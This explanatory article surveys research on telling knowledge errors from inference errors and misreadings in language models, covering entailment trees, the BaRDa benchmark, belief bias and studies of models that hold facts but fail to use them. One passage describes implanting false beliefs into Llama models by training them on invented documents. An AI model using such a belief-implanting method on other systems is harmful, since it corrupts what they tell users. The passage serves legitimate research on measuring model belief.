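# Telling knowledge errors from inference errors when an AI system gets something wrong

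## Three ways an AI system can reach a wrong answer

Error diagnosis is the attempt to find out why an AI system gave a wrong answer. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and respond to requests with new text. Such a system can go wrong by relying on something false, by drawing a conclusion that does not follow, or by answering a different question from the one it was asked. All three can produce the same wrong answer, and researchers disagree about how reliably anyone can tell them apart afterwards.

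### One question and three routes to "yes"

Suppose someone asks a system "Is a whale shark warm-blooded?" and it answers "yes". The correct answer is "no", because whale sharks are ectotherms, animals whose body temperature follows that of their surroundings. *Changes in diving behaviour and habitat use of provisioned whale sharks* (2020) relies on this fact when it uses the temperature outside the animals as a measure of the temperature inside them.

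The system may believe that whale sharks are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded, so "yes" follows from that belief, but the belief is false. This is a *knowledge error*, a wrong answer that comes from a false or missing belief about the world. A wrong guess by a system that has learned nothing about whale sharks is also a knowledge error.

A system can also reach a wrong answer from true premises (a *premise* is a statement that a step of reasoning takes as given). Suppose it reasons that whale sharks are fish, that some fish are warm-blooded, and that whale sharks are therefore warm-blooded. Both premises are true. At least 99% of fish species are cold-blooded, according to *Centralized red muscle in Odontaspis ferox and the prevalence of regional endothermy* (2023), but several tunas and several families of sharks keep parts of their bodies warmer than the water. *The Critical Role of Coefficients*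 (2026) adds the opah, which warms its whole body. These examples don't show that whale sharks are warm-blooded, and whale sharks belong to a different order from all the sharks known to warm themselves. The system's answer is an *inference error*, a wrong answer that comes from a step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises.

The last possibility is that the system is asked about a shark but answers about whales. It reasons that whales are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so whales are warm-blooded. Every premise is true and every step is valid. This is a *misreading*, a wrong answer to the question asked that would be right for the question as the system interpreted it.

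| Kind of error | Route to "yes" | Premises | Step | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | Whale sharks are mammals; mammals are warm-blooded | One is false | Follows | The one asked |
| Inference error | Whale sharks are fish; some fish are warm-blooded | True | Does not follow | The one asked |
| Misreading | Whales are mammals; mammals are warm-blooded | True | Follows | A different one |

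We can't tell from the word "yes" which of these rows applies. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that test accuracy shows whether a model got the answer right, not which failures occurred along the way. They therefore had another model, GPT-4o, label 15,282 worked answers from 15 small open models. For text-only problems, the labels included factual error, knowledge gap, context misread and logical failure. GPT-4o marked each label as present or absent, so one worked answer could have several.

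Other researchers define these errors differently. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for auditing the reasoning of language models, counts both incorrect recall and the misuse of established knowledge as knowledge errors. The "some fish" argument could count as one under that scheme, since it misuses a true fact about fish. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, has a separate category for misunderstood questions but counts missing premises as reasoning errors. A definition based on missing beliefs would count at least some of those as knowledge errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "reasoning failure" for any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. Counts of "knowledge errors" from different studies are therefore hard to compare without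 first reading the definitions.

### False premises and invalid steps in logic

Logicians drew similar distinctions long before computers. Aristotle, in *Topics*, listed four senses in which an argument is fallacious, among them that it only appears to reach a conclusion, that it reaches a conclusion other than the one proposed, and that it rests on false premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* recounts that in 1826 Richard Whately divided fallacies into logical ones, where the reasoning fails, and material ones, where a premise is "unduly assumed" or the conclusion is irrelevant. Later textbooks usually call the first group *formal fallacies*. The "some fish" argument is a standard example, known as the undistributed middle. The term "fish" should link whale sharks to warm blood, but it can't because neither premise is about all fish. Read (1914), in *Logic*, adopted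 Whately's remark that a fallacy lies in the premises, in the conclusion, or in the attempt to connect the two, which closely matches the whale shark table. For Read, a fault in the conclusion meant proving something other than the point at issue, as a system does when it proves that whales are warm-blooded.

The logicians also noticed that false premises can lead to a true conclusion. In Read's example, all who square the circle are great mathematicians and Newton squared the circle, so Newton was a great mathematician. A system could likewise answer "no" about the whale shark by reasoning from the false premises that whale sharks are mammals and that mammals are cold-blooded. An examiner who looked only at answers would mark it correct. Nyandwi and colleagues call a correct answer with wrong reasoning a "lucky guess".

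### What an outsider can see of the route

Some AI systems write out at least part of how they reach an answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are its *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once, then fitted each line of the riddle to that answer, explaining that a white sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans. Both models gave an explanation, but only the reasoning model wrote its explanation before answering, when it could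 still affect the answer.

For the whale shark, written reasoning might contain the sentence "whale sharks are mammals", the argument from some fish, or a paragraph about whales. Any of these would seem to explain the error. The programmer Armin Ronacher noted in August 2026 that reasoning traces are usually hidden from users, although open-weight models, whose inner numbers anyone can download, reveal them. He also stressed that the model writes its reasoning into a scratchpad as ordinary text, the same medium as its final answer. But it is disputed whether that text records what actually produced the answer.

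A model's learned information is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Nobody can look up "whale sharks are fish" in a list of weights, so many researchers test for it by observing the model's behaviour. A *stored fact* is one that a model can reproduce from its weights in response to at least one prompt, without outside sources such as a web search.

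Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned that idea into a procedure. They cut off Wikipedia passages just before the name or date that completed a fact, then asked the model either to continue the passage or to answer a question placed at the end of it. They sampled eight responses to each task and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right. They switched reasoning off for this test because a model that reasons might work out the fact from other things it has stored.

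The words "under some prompt" matter in this definition because a model may produce a fact in response to one question but not another. Calderon and colleagues say a model "knows" a fact only if it passes on four questions about it, two wordings that ask for one part of the fact and two that ask for the other. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. By their standard, it has stored the fact but does not know it. "The model did not know" can therefore mean either that the fact is absent from the weights or that it is there but the model did not produce it in response to this question.

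### What it means for a model to believe something

Tests for stored facts check for true statements, but a knowledge error may involve a falsehood that the model treats as true. This is usually called a "belief", meaning that the model asserts the statement and acts on it across contexts. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A system that believes whale sharks are mammals should say so when asked, include them in a list of mammals, and predict that they come to the surface to breathe. A single "yes" to the question about warm blood is very weak evidence of that belief.

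*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests models for belief in this sense. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on invented documents in which a false claim was true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They then checked whether the claim appeared in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also argued with the model about the claim. Many implanted claims appeared in the related tasks, and the models still held them after the arguments. Other claims held only in some settings. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.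 Belief in this sense comes in degrees, so a diagnosis based on one setting can miss it or overstate it.

One can also question whether the word "belief" should be applied to AI systems at all. According to interpretationism, a philosophical view, a system has a given set of beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test the prediction part and leave open whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they made 16 different requests, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They then used some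 of the responses to infer a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other responses.

This worked well for the most capable models, whose predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but much less well for weaker ones. Talk of a "false belief" is therefore better justified for the best recent systems than for the older and smaller ones that many studies of error used. Smolin and Wilder tested only situations where the unknown had two possible values, such as whether a patient has the disease, which they describe as a very limited part of what people use language models for.

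### Why the kind of error matters, and where opinions divide

Different errors seem to call for different repairs. Training a model on the fact that whale sharks are fish might correct the belief that they are mammals, but it would not help a system that already used that fact and still reasoned its way to "yes". Different errors also call for different checkers. Catching the false premise takes some knowledge of biology, but a checker without any can see that a claim about "some fish" doesn't support the conclusion. The person who asked the question is best placed to notice that the system misread it.

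There are four main views on how to tell which kind of error occurred. The most direct approach, from work on question-answering systems that explain their answers, is to have the system state its premises and steps, then check whether each premise is true and each step follows. Researchers who test stored knowledge are wary of this because stating a false premise does not show that the model lacks the true one. A model that misclassifies whale sharks in its explanation may correctly say they are fish when asked separately.

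Research on school pupils' misconceptions suggests collecting more wrong answers before deciding what caused the first one. If a system says whale sharks are warm-blooded because it classifies them as mammals, it should also get their breathing wrong. If it infers this from the fact that some fish are warm-blooded, it should say the same of cod. If compound names confuse it, it may also say that catfish have fur. A mistake that never recurs was probably a slip.

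The sceptical view comes from logic. Adding the unspoken premise "all fish are warm-blooded" to the "some fish" argument makes the argument valid but gives it a false premise. The inference error has become a knowledge error, though the answer is still "yes". Read conceded in 1914 that fallacies in general have this problem, since one blunder can fall into several classes depending on how one looks at it.

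These views differ most visibly on misreading, because a system that misreads "whale shark" as "whale" may write nearly the same thing as one that infers from the name that a whale shark is a kind of whale. People also disagree about the evidence: whether human or machine judges give the same error the same label, whether written reasoning deserves any trust, and whether a network keeps its facts and its inferences in separate places. The practical disputes are about whether a diagnosis predicts which repair will work, and who should check for each kind of error and take responsibility for it.

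## The case for checking each premise and each step

A valid step cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If a system writes out everything it relied on and still gets the answer wrong, at least one premise is false or at least one step is invalid, unless it answered a different question from the one the user asked. Anyone who checks every premise and step should therefore find the fault. They can do this by answering a series of small yes-or-no questions instead of the hard question of why the system went wrong.

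### Answers built as trees

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle developed this approach between 2021 and 2023. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues had trained annotators explain the correct answers to 1,840 school science questions. Each explanation is a tree that starts from simple facts and combines a few at a time into intermediate conclusions until it reaches the answer. One step combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with the rule that reflective objects reflect light to conclude that mirrors reflect light. The collection, called EntailmentBank, contains 5,881 steps and took about 600 hours of paid work.

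The annotators judged a step good if the premises *entailed* the conclusion, meaning that a person would reasonably draw the conclusion if the premises were true. This standard is looser than validity in formal logic, which allows no exceptions.

Dalvi and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, to write such trees. Even when they gave it exactly the facts it needed, only 35.3% of its trees fully matched the annotators' trees. But the researchers could usually identify where a tree had gone wrong. In a sample of 50 imperfect trees, about half used the wrong starting facts or left one out, and about a fifth had the right facts but an invalid step. In one of those, the model concluded that a person looking into a dark room can see the person inside. About a quarter of the sample were valid trees that the annotators had built differently, so comparing trees with the annotators'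 versions overstates the number of errors.

EntailmentBank explains answers that someone already knows to be right. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used trees to choose the answer. For each candidate answer, their program generates premises that might support it. It then puts each premise back to the same model as a true-or-false question, and separately has the model judge whether the step is valid. Each judgement is a number between 0 and 1, and the score of a one-step argument is their product:

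score = (premise 1) × (premise 2) × … × (step)

Multiplying the scores of two premises at 0.9 and a step at 0.8 gives about 0.65, so one doubtful premise or step lowers the score of the whole argument. Entailer keeps breaking premises into further premises as long as this raises the score. For example, the model had low confidence that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high confidence that armour is metal and that metals conduct electricity. Entailer answered 75.2% of 500 science questions correctly, the same as when the model answered directly, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy.

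Tafjord and colleagues examined the 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. They attributed 33% of these failures to a false belief, 47% to bad reasoning and 20% to faulty questions. One false belief was that desert plants grow closer together as water runs out. One example of bad reasoning was inferring that new leaves grow in autumn from the facts that old leaves fall in autumn and that new leaves grow.

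Some of these labels don't fit the definitions of knowledge error and inference error used here. Of the 47 percentage points for bad reasoning, 20 came from arguments in which a premise just reworded the wrong answer. A false statement follows from itself, so most of these look like knowledge errors. Reclassifying them would raise the share of knowledge errors to about half and cut inference errors to about a quarter. Another 8 points came from arguments like this one: seeds are often found inside fruits, a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both premises are true, and many people would accept the step. Under the loose standard of entailment, an argument can therefore reach a false conclusion with nothing obviously wrong in its premises or reasoning.

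Trees also let people correct a system. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a program that lets users reject a premise, supply a missing one or block a bad step. In one exchange, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, because pennies are supposedly made of magnetic metal. When the user replied that pennies are made of copper, TeachMe answered yes again, but its new explanation included the premise that magnets attract copper. The user rejected that too, and TeachMe changed its answer to no. It later used the stored correction to answer a question about a copper pan. The first explanation had not revealed the false belief about copper, so a checker may need more than one explanation to find such an error.

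In a trial, eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected TeachMe on five questions, and its average score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Seven of the 208 answers went from right to wrong. After one user added the fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, TeachMe chose penguins over salmon when asked which animals breathe with gills.

Both programs count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. That is a much weaker test than the one Slocum and colleagues used, and a model can pass it for two statements that contradict each other. REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), deals with contradictions by collecting related beliefs and switching some between true and false until the set is as consistent as possible. But a consistent set of beliefs can still be false, so somebody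 has to check the premises against the facts.

### Grading facts and steps separately

*BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) turned the approach into a test that can be run on any model. Its dataset, usually written BaRDa, contains 3,000 steps (1,787 valid and 1,213 invalid) made up of 9,000 statements (6,681 true and 2,319 false). Some of the steps come from EntailmentBank, and the models Entailer and GPT-3 generated the rest. Three crowdworkers judged each generated statement and step, the majority judgement became the label, and the researchers favoured the examples with the most agreement.

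The dataset deliberately includes all four combinations of good or bad facts with good or bad reasoning steps. The facts include the conclusion as well as the premises.

| Facts | Step | Example | Number of steps | GPT-4's accuracy in judging the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armour is metal; metal conducts electricity; so armour conducts electricity | 1,178 | 92.1% |
| All true | Invalid | Armour is metal; metal conducts heat; so armour conducts electricity | 541 | 42.1% |
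| At least one false | Valid | Armour is metal; metal conducts water; so armour conducts water | 609 | 75.2% |
| At least one false | Invalid | Armour is wood; wood conducts heat; so armour conducts electricity | 672 | 90.0% |

A model receives three scores:

truth = statements judged correctly ÷ all statements

reasoning = steps judged correctly ÷ all steps

consistency = 1 − (steps whose premises the model accepts but whose conclusion it rejects ÷ steps whose premises it accepts)

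Clark and colleagues calculated consistency using only the steps that the model itself rated valid. GPT-4 accepted both the premises and the step in 1,344 cases and accepted the conclusion in 1,251 of them, a consistency of 93.1%. A model that accepted everything would score 100%. Curie, a small version of GPT-3 that rated almost every step valid, had the highest consistency of the four models tested, at 98.1%.

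GPT-4 led on the other two measures, with 87.1% for truth and 79.2% for reasoning. The best evidence that these are separate abilities is that GPT-3.5 scored higher than the full version of GPT-3 on truth (82.6% to 80.6%) but lower on reasoning (71.8% to 78.0%). A single accuracy score would have hidden that difference. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

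The truth score also depends on a correct answer key. An illustrative table in the BaRDa paper marks "copper is magnetic" and "a penny is magnetic" as true and "Phobos orbits Mars" as false, but magnets do not pick up copper, and Phobos is a moon of Mars. The imaginary model in the table matches the key on all three statements and scores 8 out of 9 for truth. With a correct key, it would score 5. Its reasoning score would stay at 2 out of 3, because whether a step follows does not depend on whether its premises are true. Its consistency score would not change either, because it uses no key. The earlier Entailer paper, by the same three researchers, used "copper is magnetic" as its example of a false belief.

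The table contains simplified examples and made-up scores, so these slips do not affect the results for real models. But the dataset also has some doubtful entries. Its answer key lists "soil does not contain energy" as true, so GPT-4's disagreement counts as an error. On statements that every crowdworker had marked true, GPT-4's truth score was 91.9%. A checker who relies on a faulty key will report some correct answers as knowledge errors and miss some real knowledge errors.

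### Belief bias

GPT-4's 42.1% means it accepted more than half of the invalid steps in which every statement was true. Suppose someone argues that whale sharks are fish, that some fish are cold-blooded, and that whale sharks are therefore cold-blooded. This argument has the same flaw as the argument that they are warm-blooded, but the flaw is easier to miss because the conclusion is true.

People also tend to accept a step because its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call *belief bias*. In the classic experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and varied separately whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable. People accepted believable conclusions more often whether or not they followed, and the effect was larger for invalid arguments. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on BaRDa, where the truth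 of the statements changed its accuracy by 48 points on invalid steps and by 17 points on valid ones.

The 42.1% matters less for diagnosing wrong answers than it seems to, because it concerns arguments whose conclusions are true. It mostly affects intermediate steps and right answers reached by bad reasoning. A wrong answer is a false conclusion, and GPT-4 caught 90.0% of the invalid steps in arguments that contained a false statement. However, it also rejected about a quarter of the valid steps in such arguments, and a checker who did the same would sometimes report an inference error when the step was valid and the premise was false. The 90.0% may also overstate GPT-4's ability to judge logic, since a judge could score well by rejecting every argument that contained a false statement.

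Later work suggests that models can overcome this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored models separately on whether a conclusion follows and on whether it is plausible. The models did well on the first and struggled with the second, which is the opposite of the human tendency. In 2026 the organisers of SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, set a task that penalises belief bias heavily. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

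score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + bias))

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that used a small model trained on arguments generated from fixed logical patterns. In English, it reached 100% accuracy with no measurable bias. On a harder version with several languages and irrelevant premises, it had 89.06% accuracy and a bias of 2.89 points, for a score of 37.78 under the scoring rule. A checker can therefore learn to ignore whether a conclusion is believable, at least for arguments in a standard form, which ordinary explanations rarely follow.

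### Scoring ordinary written reasoning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning*, applied the same division to reasoning that models write freely. They had GPT-4o split each response into steps and gave it two scores. For the *Knowledge Index*, GPT-4o picks out the factual claim in each step, retrieves the relevant passage from medical textbooks and judges whether the two agree:

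Knowledge Index = steps consistent with the textbooks ÷ all steps

*Information Gain* measures how much the steps help to reach the right answer. After each step, a separate model calculates the probability of the correct answer given the question and the steps so far. Wu and colleagues convert this probability into *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty that falls as the probability rises. For an answer of a single token, the unit of text a model handles, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

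Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] ÷ t

PPL₀ is the perplexity before any step, and t is the number of steps. The following example uses invented probabilities for the question "Is a whale shark warm-blooded?" The correct answer is "no".

| Step | True? | Probability of "no" | Perplexity | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 4 | |
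| Whale sharks are reptiles | No | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Reptiles are cold-blooded | Yes | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Whale sharks live in warm seas | Yes | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |

After two steps the Knowledge Index is 0.5 and Information Gain is 1.375. The false statement about reptiles lowers the Knowledge Index but brings the model closer to the right answer. The true but useless statement about warm seas then raises the Knowledge Index to 0.67 and lowers Information Gain to 0.92.

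Wu and colleagues used these scores to compare two ways of training 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked examples, while reinforcement learning rewards it for right answers. The team calculated the Knowledge Index only for medicine.

| Training | Knowledge Index, medicine | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
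| Neither | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning improved the factual accuracy of the models' reasoning most, but reduced Information Gain by more than a third on average. Reinforcement learning improved both. It also raised maths accuracy more, from 40.5% to 61.7%, compared with 51.9% for fine-tuning.

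Information Gain measures how efficiently the reasoning approaches the right answer, so the drop after fine-tuning doesn't show that the models drew more invalid conclusions. In the formula, every perplexity except the first and last cancels out, leaving (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) ÷ t. A model that makes the same overall progress in twice as many steps gets half the score, and Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to redundant steps. An invalid step that happens to move the model toward the right answer will raise the score. To find inference errors, one would still have to check whether each step follows.

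The Knowledge Index also misses knowledge errors that come from a missing belief, because a fact that the model never mentions cannot lower the score. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) addresses this by measuring both *knowledge precision*, the share of facts in the reasoning that are correct, and *knowledge recall*, the share of the necessary facts that appear in it. But a model may know a fact that it leaves out. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the Knowledge Index although it teaches a model few new facts. They attribute the increase to reinforcement learning steering the model away from lines of reasoning that contain false claims. On a question about hearing loss after chemotherapy, a model with only fine-tuning blamed carboplatin and misdescribed how the drug works. After reinforcement learning, the same model correctly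 chose cisplatin.

*IsoSci* (2026) separates knowledge from reasoning without grading any steps. It uses pairs of science problems that have the same logical structure but need facts from different fields. Suppose a model gets one problem in a pair wrong with its reasoning mode off but right with it on. If the same happens with the other problem, the improvement probably comes from better reasoning about the shared structure. If only one problem improves, the benchmark counts the improvement as dependent on knowledge. That overstates the role of knowledge, because reasoning may have helped only with the harder problem.

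### Sorting by tags and by logic

Another idea is to train the model to label its own steps. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write training examples with a marker before each step identifying it as memory or reasoning. They then trained several small open models on these examples. The markers seemed to help, since average accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.6 points for Llama 2 7B when the researchers shuffled them during training.

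The labels were less reliable for reasoning than for memory. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the steps that Llama 3.1 8B had tagged. It judged that 89 to 94% of the steps tagged as memory contained factual knowledge, but that only 71 to 78% of those tagged as reasoning were reasoning. They also used GPT-4o to sort Llama's wrong answers, and it attributed 98.3% of them to reasoning on one set of questions and about 79% on each of the other two. Jin and colleagues concede that some steps in complicated arguments may not be clearly either recall or reasoning.

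One of the researchers' examples raises a further doubt. The model was asked where a revolving door is convenient for two-way traffic but also serves as a security measure. The right answer was a bank, but the model chose another building. The researchers classed this as a reasoning error because the model's facts were accurate but it had overlooked security. If the model was answering a question only about two-way traffic, however, it misread the question, and their scheme has no category for misreading.

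*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes Drowzee, a program that takes facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, derives new facts by formal rules, and turns them into questions with known answers. One question was whether the cartoon series *Ben 10* aired between one and three years after 2000. Claude 3.5 correctly stated that it ran from December 2005 to April 2008, but then made an inference error, concluding that this "clearly falls within the specified period from 2001 to 2003".

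To sort such errors automatically, Drowzee converts the model's explanation into a network of things and the relations between them, and does the same for the correct facts. It then compares the two networks with this formula, once for the things and once for the relations:

similarity = items in both networks ÷ items in either network

Drowzee records an inference error when the relations in an answer score below 0.8, and a knowledge error when the entities do. If both score below 0.8, it records both errors. Across nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, about half of the errors on average were inference errors and 42.0% were knowledge errors. Between 7.9% and 21.1% were both.

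The overlap doesn't count against the approach, since a system can start from a false premise and also reason badly from it. On these figures, roughly four in five errors or more had a single label, though that partly reflects how Drowzee assigns labels. A model that wrongly believes whale sharks are not fish has the right entities but the wrong relation between them, so Drowzee could label this false belief an inference error. An explanation that uses different but valid steps could also score badly, as some of the T5 trees did against EntailmentBank.

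### Tracing an error to its source

In a long argument, one early mistake can make every later conclusion false. Checking each step against everything before it then produces a confusing list of errors. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) links each step to the earlier statements it needs and checks it against those alone. It classifies steps that follow from faulty premises separately, as "accumulation errors".

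*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an algebra example. A model miscopies 2/5 from the question as 3/5. From x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 it derives 5x = 9x − 20, when the last number should be 21. It then solves this equation correctly and gets x = 5. The miscopied fraction contradicts the question, the derivation is invalid, and the final step is valid but inherits the earlier errors.

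The ARES method checks each new claim using only claims that have already passed. When the checking model's verdict on a claim is uncertain, ARES repeats the process many times, including the claim in some runs and leaving it out of others in proportion to how likely it is to follow. The claim's score is its average across the runs. For a ten-step argument, about 300 runs are enough to keep every score within 0.1 of its true average with 95% confidence. That guarantee covers only sampling error, and the checking model's verdicts may still be biased.

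ARES had an F1 score of 90.3% on long artificial arguments (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms). Its average across four benchmarks was 72.1%, and on one of them, simply asking a language model to judge the whole argument worked as well or better. The method also depends on the starting statements being true, so it can find inference errors but needs a separate fact-checker to find false premises.

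For diagnosis, an error's label should describe the original mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, requires this. If a model wrongly claims to hear a dog bark and uses that claim to choose an answer, the later step gets the same error type as the claim. Otherwise, one false premise would count as several reasoning errors.

A mistake in the written reasoning may also not have affected the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which earlier statements each step in a reasoning model's output depends on. It found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought, and another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right. A checker who finds a false premise therefore has to show that the wrong answer depended on it.

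## The case that models fail to use facts they hold

Researchers who test stored knowledge argue that models give many wrong answers despite holding the right fact, and that dividing errors into knowledge errors and inference errors leaves out a large class between the two.

Some of these errors are *recall failures*, in which the model has stored a fact but does not produce it when asked directly. For example, a system that has stored the fact that whale sharks are fish still answers "a mammal" when asked what kind of animal they are. Others are *deployment failures*, in which the model states a fact correctly when asked for it alone but does not use it to answer a question that depends on it. For example, the system answers that whale sharks are fish, then answers in a separate conversation that they are warm-blooded. In both cases the model has the fact, and its reasoning may contain no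 invalid step.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a model gets an answer wrong out of ignorance or despite knowing it. They tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on two large collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, once by taking the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness. The researchers attributed the error to ignorance if none of the six answers was right, and concluded that the model knew the answer if all six were.

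They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. The mildest told the model to be factual and precise, and another made the request in the voice of an invented character. A third, which contained spelling mistakes, described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The harshest showed the model three other questions with wrong answers. Any wrong answer to a known question counted as an error despite knowledge. The first three introductions produced such errors on 4 to 14% of the known questions, and the harshest on 11 to 24%. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

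The label "ignorance" is less reliable than the label "knowledge". Six right answers are good evidence that the model has stored a fact, but six wrong answers to one wording don't show that the fact is absent, because the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently. Some of the errors that the researchers attributed to ignorance may therefore be recall failures.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested the split using *steering*, which changes a network's internal activity while it answers. The researchers measured the average difference between activity during right answers and activity during wrong ones, then added that difference as the model worked. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help only if the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of the errors despite knowledge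 and 5 to 7% of the errors from ignorance.

That difference supports the split, but less strongly than it might seem. The model usually answered each question in the knowledge group correctly, so anything that disrupted a wrong answer would tend to restore the right one. Steering also failed to correct about four in five of those errors.

Simhi and colleagues had also asked in 2024 whether these kinds of answer look different inside the network. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity, to sort answers into three groups: right, wrong from ignorance, and wrong despite knowledge. The probes were correct about 50% of the time with the milder introductions and 60 to 70% when the prompt contained wrong answers, compared with 33% for guessing. They detect a real difference, but they mislabel about 30 to 50% of answers, which is too many to diagnose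 a single error. The results also don't show whether the signal helps to produce the answer. Only experiments that alter the network can settle that.

Researchers must also build the data for such tests separately for each model. The 2024 study measured the overlap between two models' lists of questions by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. For questions whose answers the models held, the overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. But among questions whose answers both models held, their errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36. When Llama holds an answer but gets the question wrong, Mistral usually gets it right. Many earlier studies trained probes on a standard set of true and false answers without checking which answers the model held. Probes trained that way were always worse at detecting errors despite knowledge than probes trained on the model's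 own errors.

### Confidence as a clue

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can give a wrong answer confidently even when it holds the right one. An examiner therefore can't safely treat hesitant wrong answers as gaps in the model's knowledge and confident ones as false beliefs.

They again began with questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then looked for wrong answers under two other prompts, one written in the voice of a child with a school project. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and *semantic entropy*, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors made despite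 knowledge had confidence above the threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used more natural prompts and found a range of 9 to 43%.

The confident errors also recurred across prompts: on TriviaQA, Llama's high-probability errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random samples of its errors. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. Under the child prompt, about a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

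Simhi and colleagues show that an examiner can't infer a false belief from confidence alone. They did not study confident errors caused by ignorance, so their results don't show how well confidence would separate the two kinds of error.

### Ten questions about each fact

The models in these studies had at most 27 billion parameters, and better models may not have the same problem. In early 2026, Calderon and colleagues, whose definitions of a stored fact and a known fact appear above, tested 13 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

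The researchers built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out suitable names, dates and other details from 10,000 pages and wrote questions about them. It then searched the web for alternative answers, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. They also checked 237 facts by hand because the leading models had all failed at least one question about them, and removed 43 of them.

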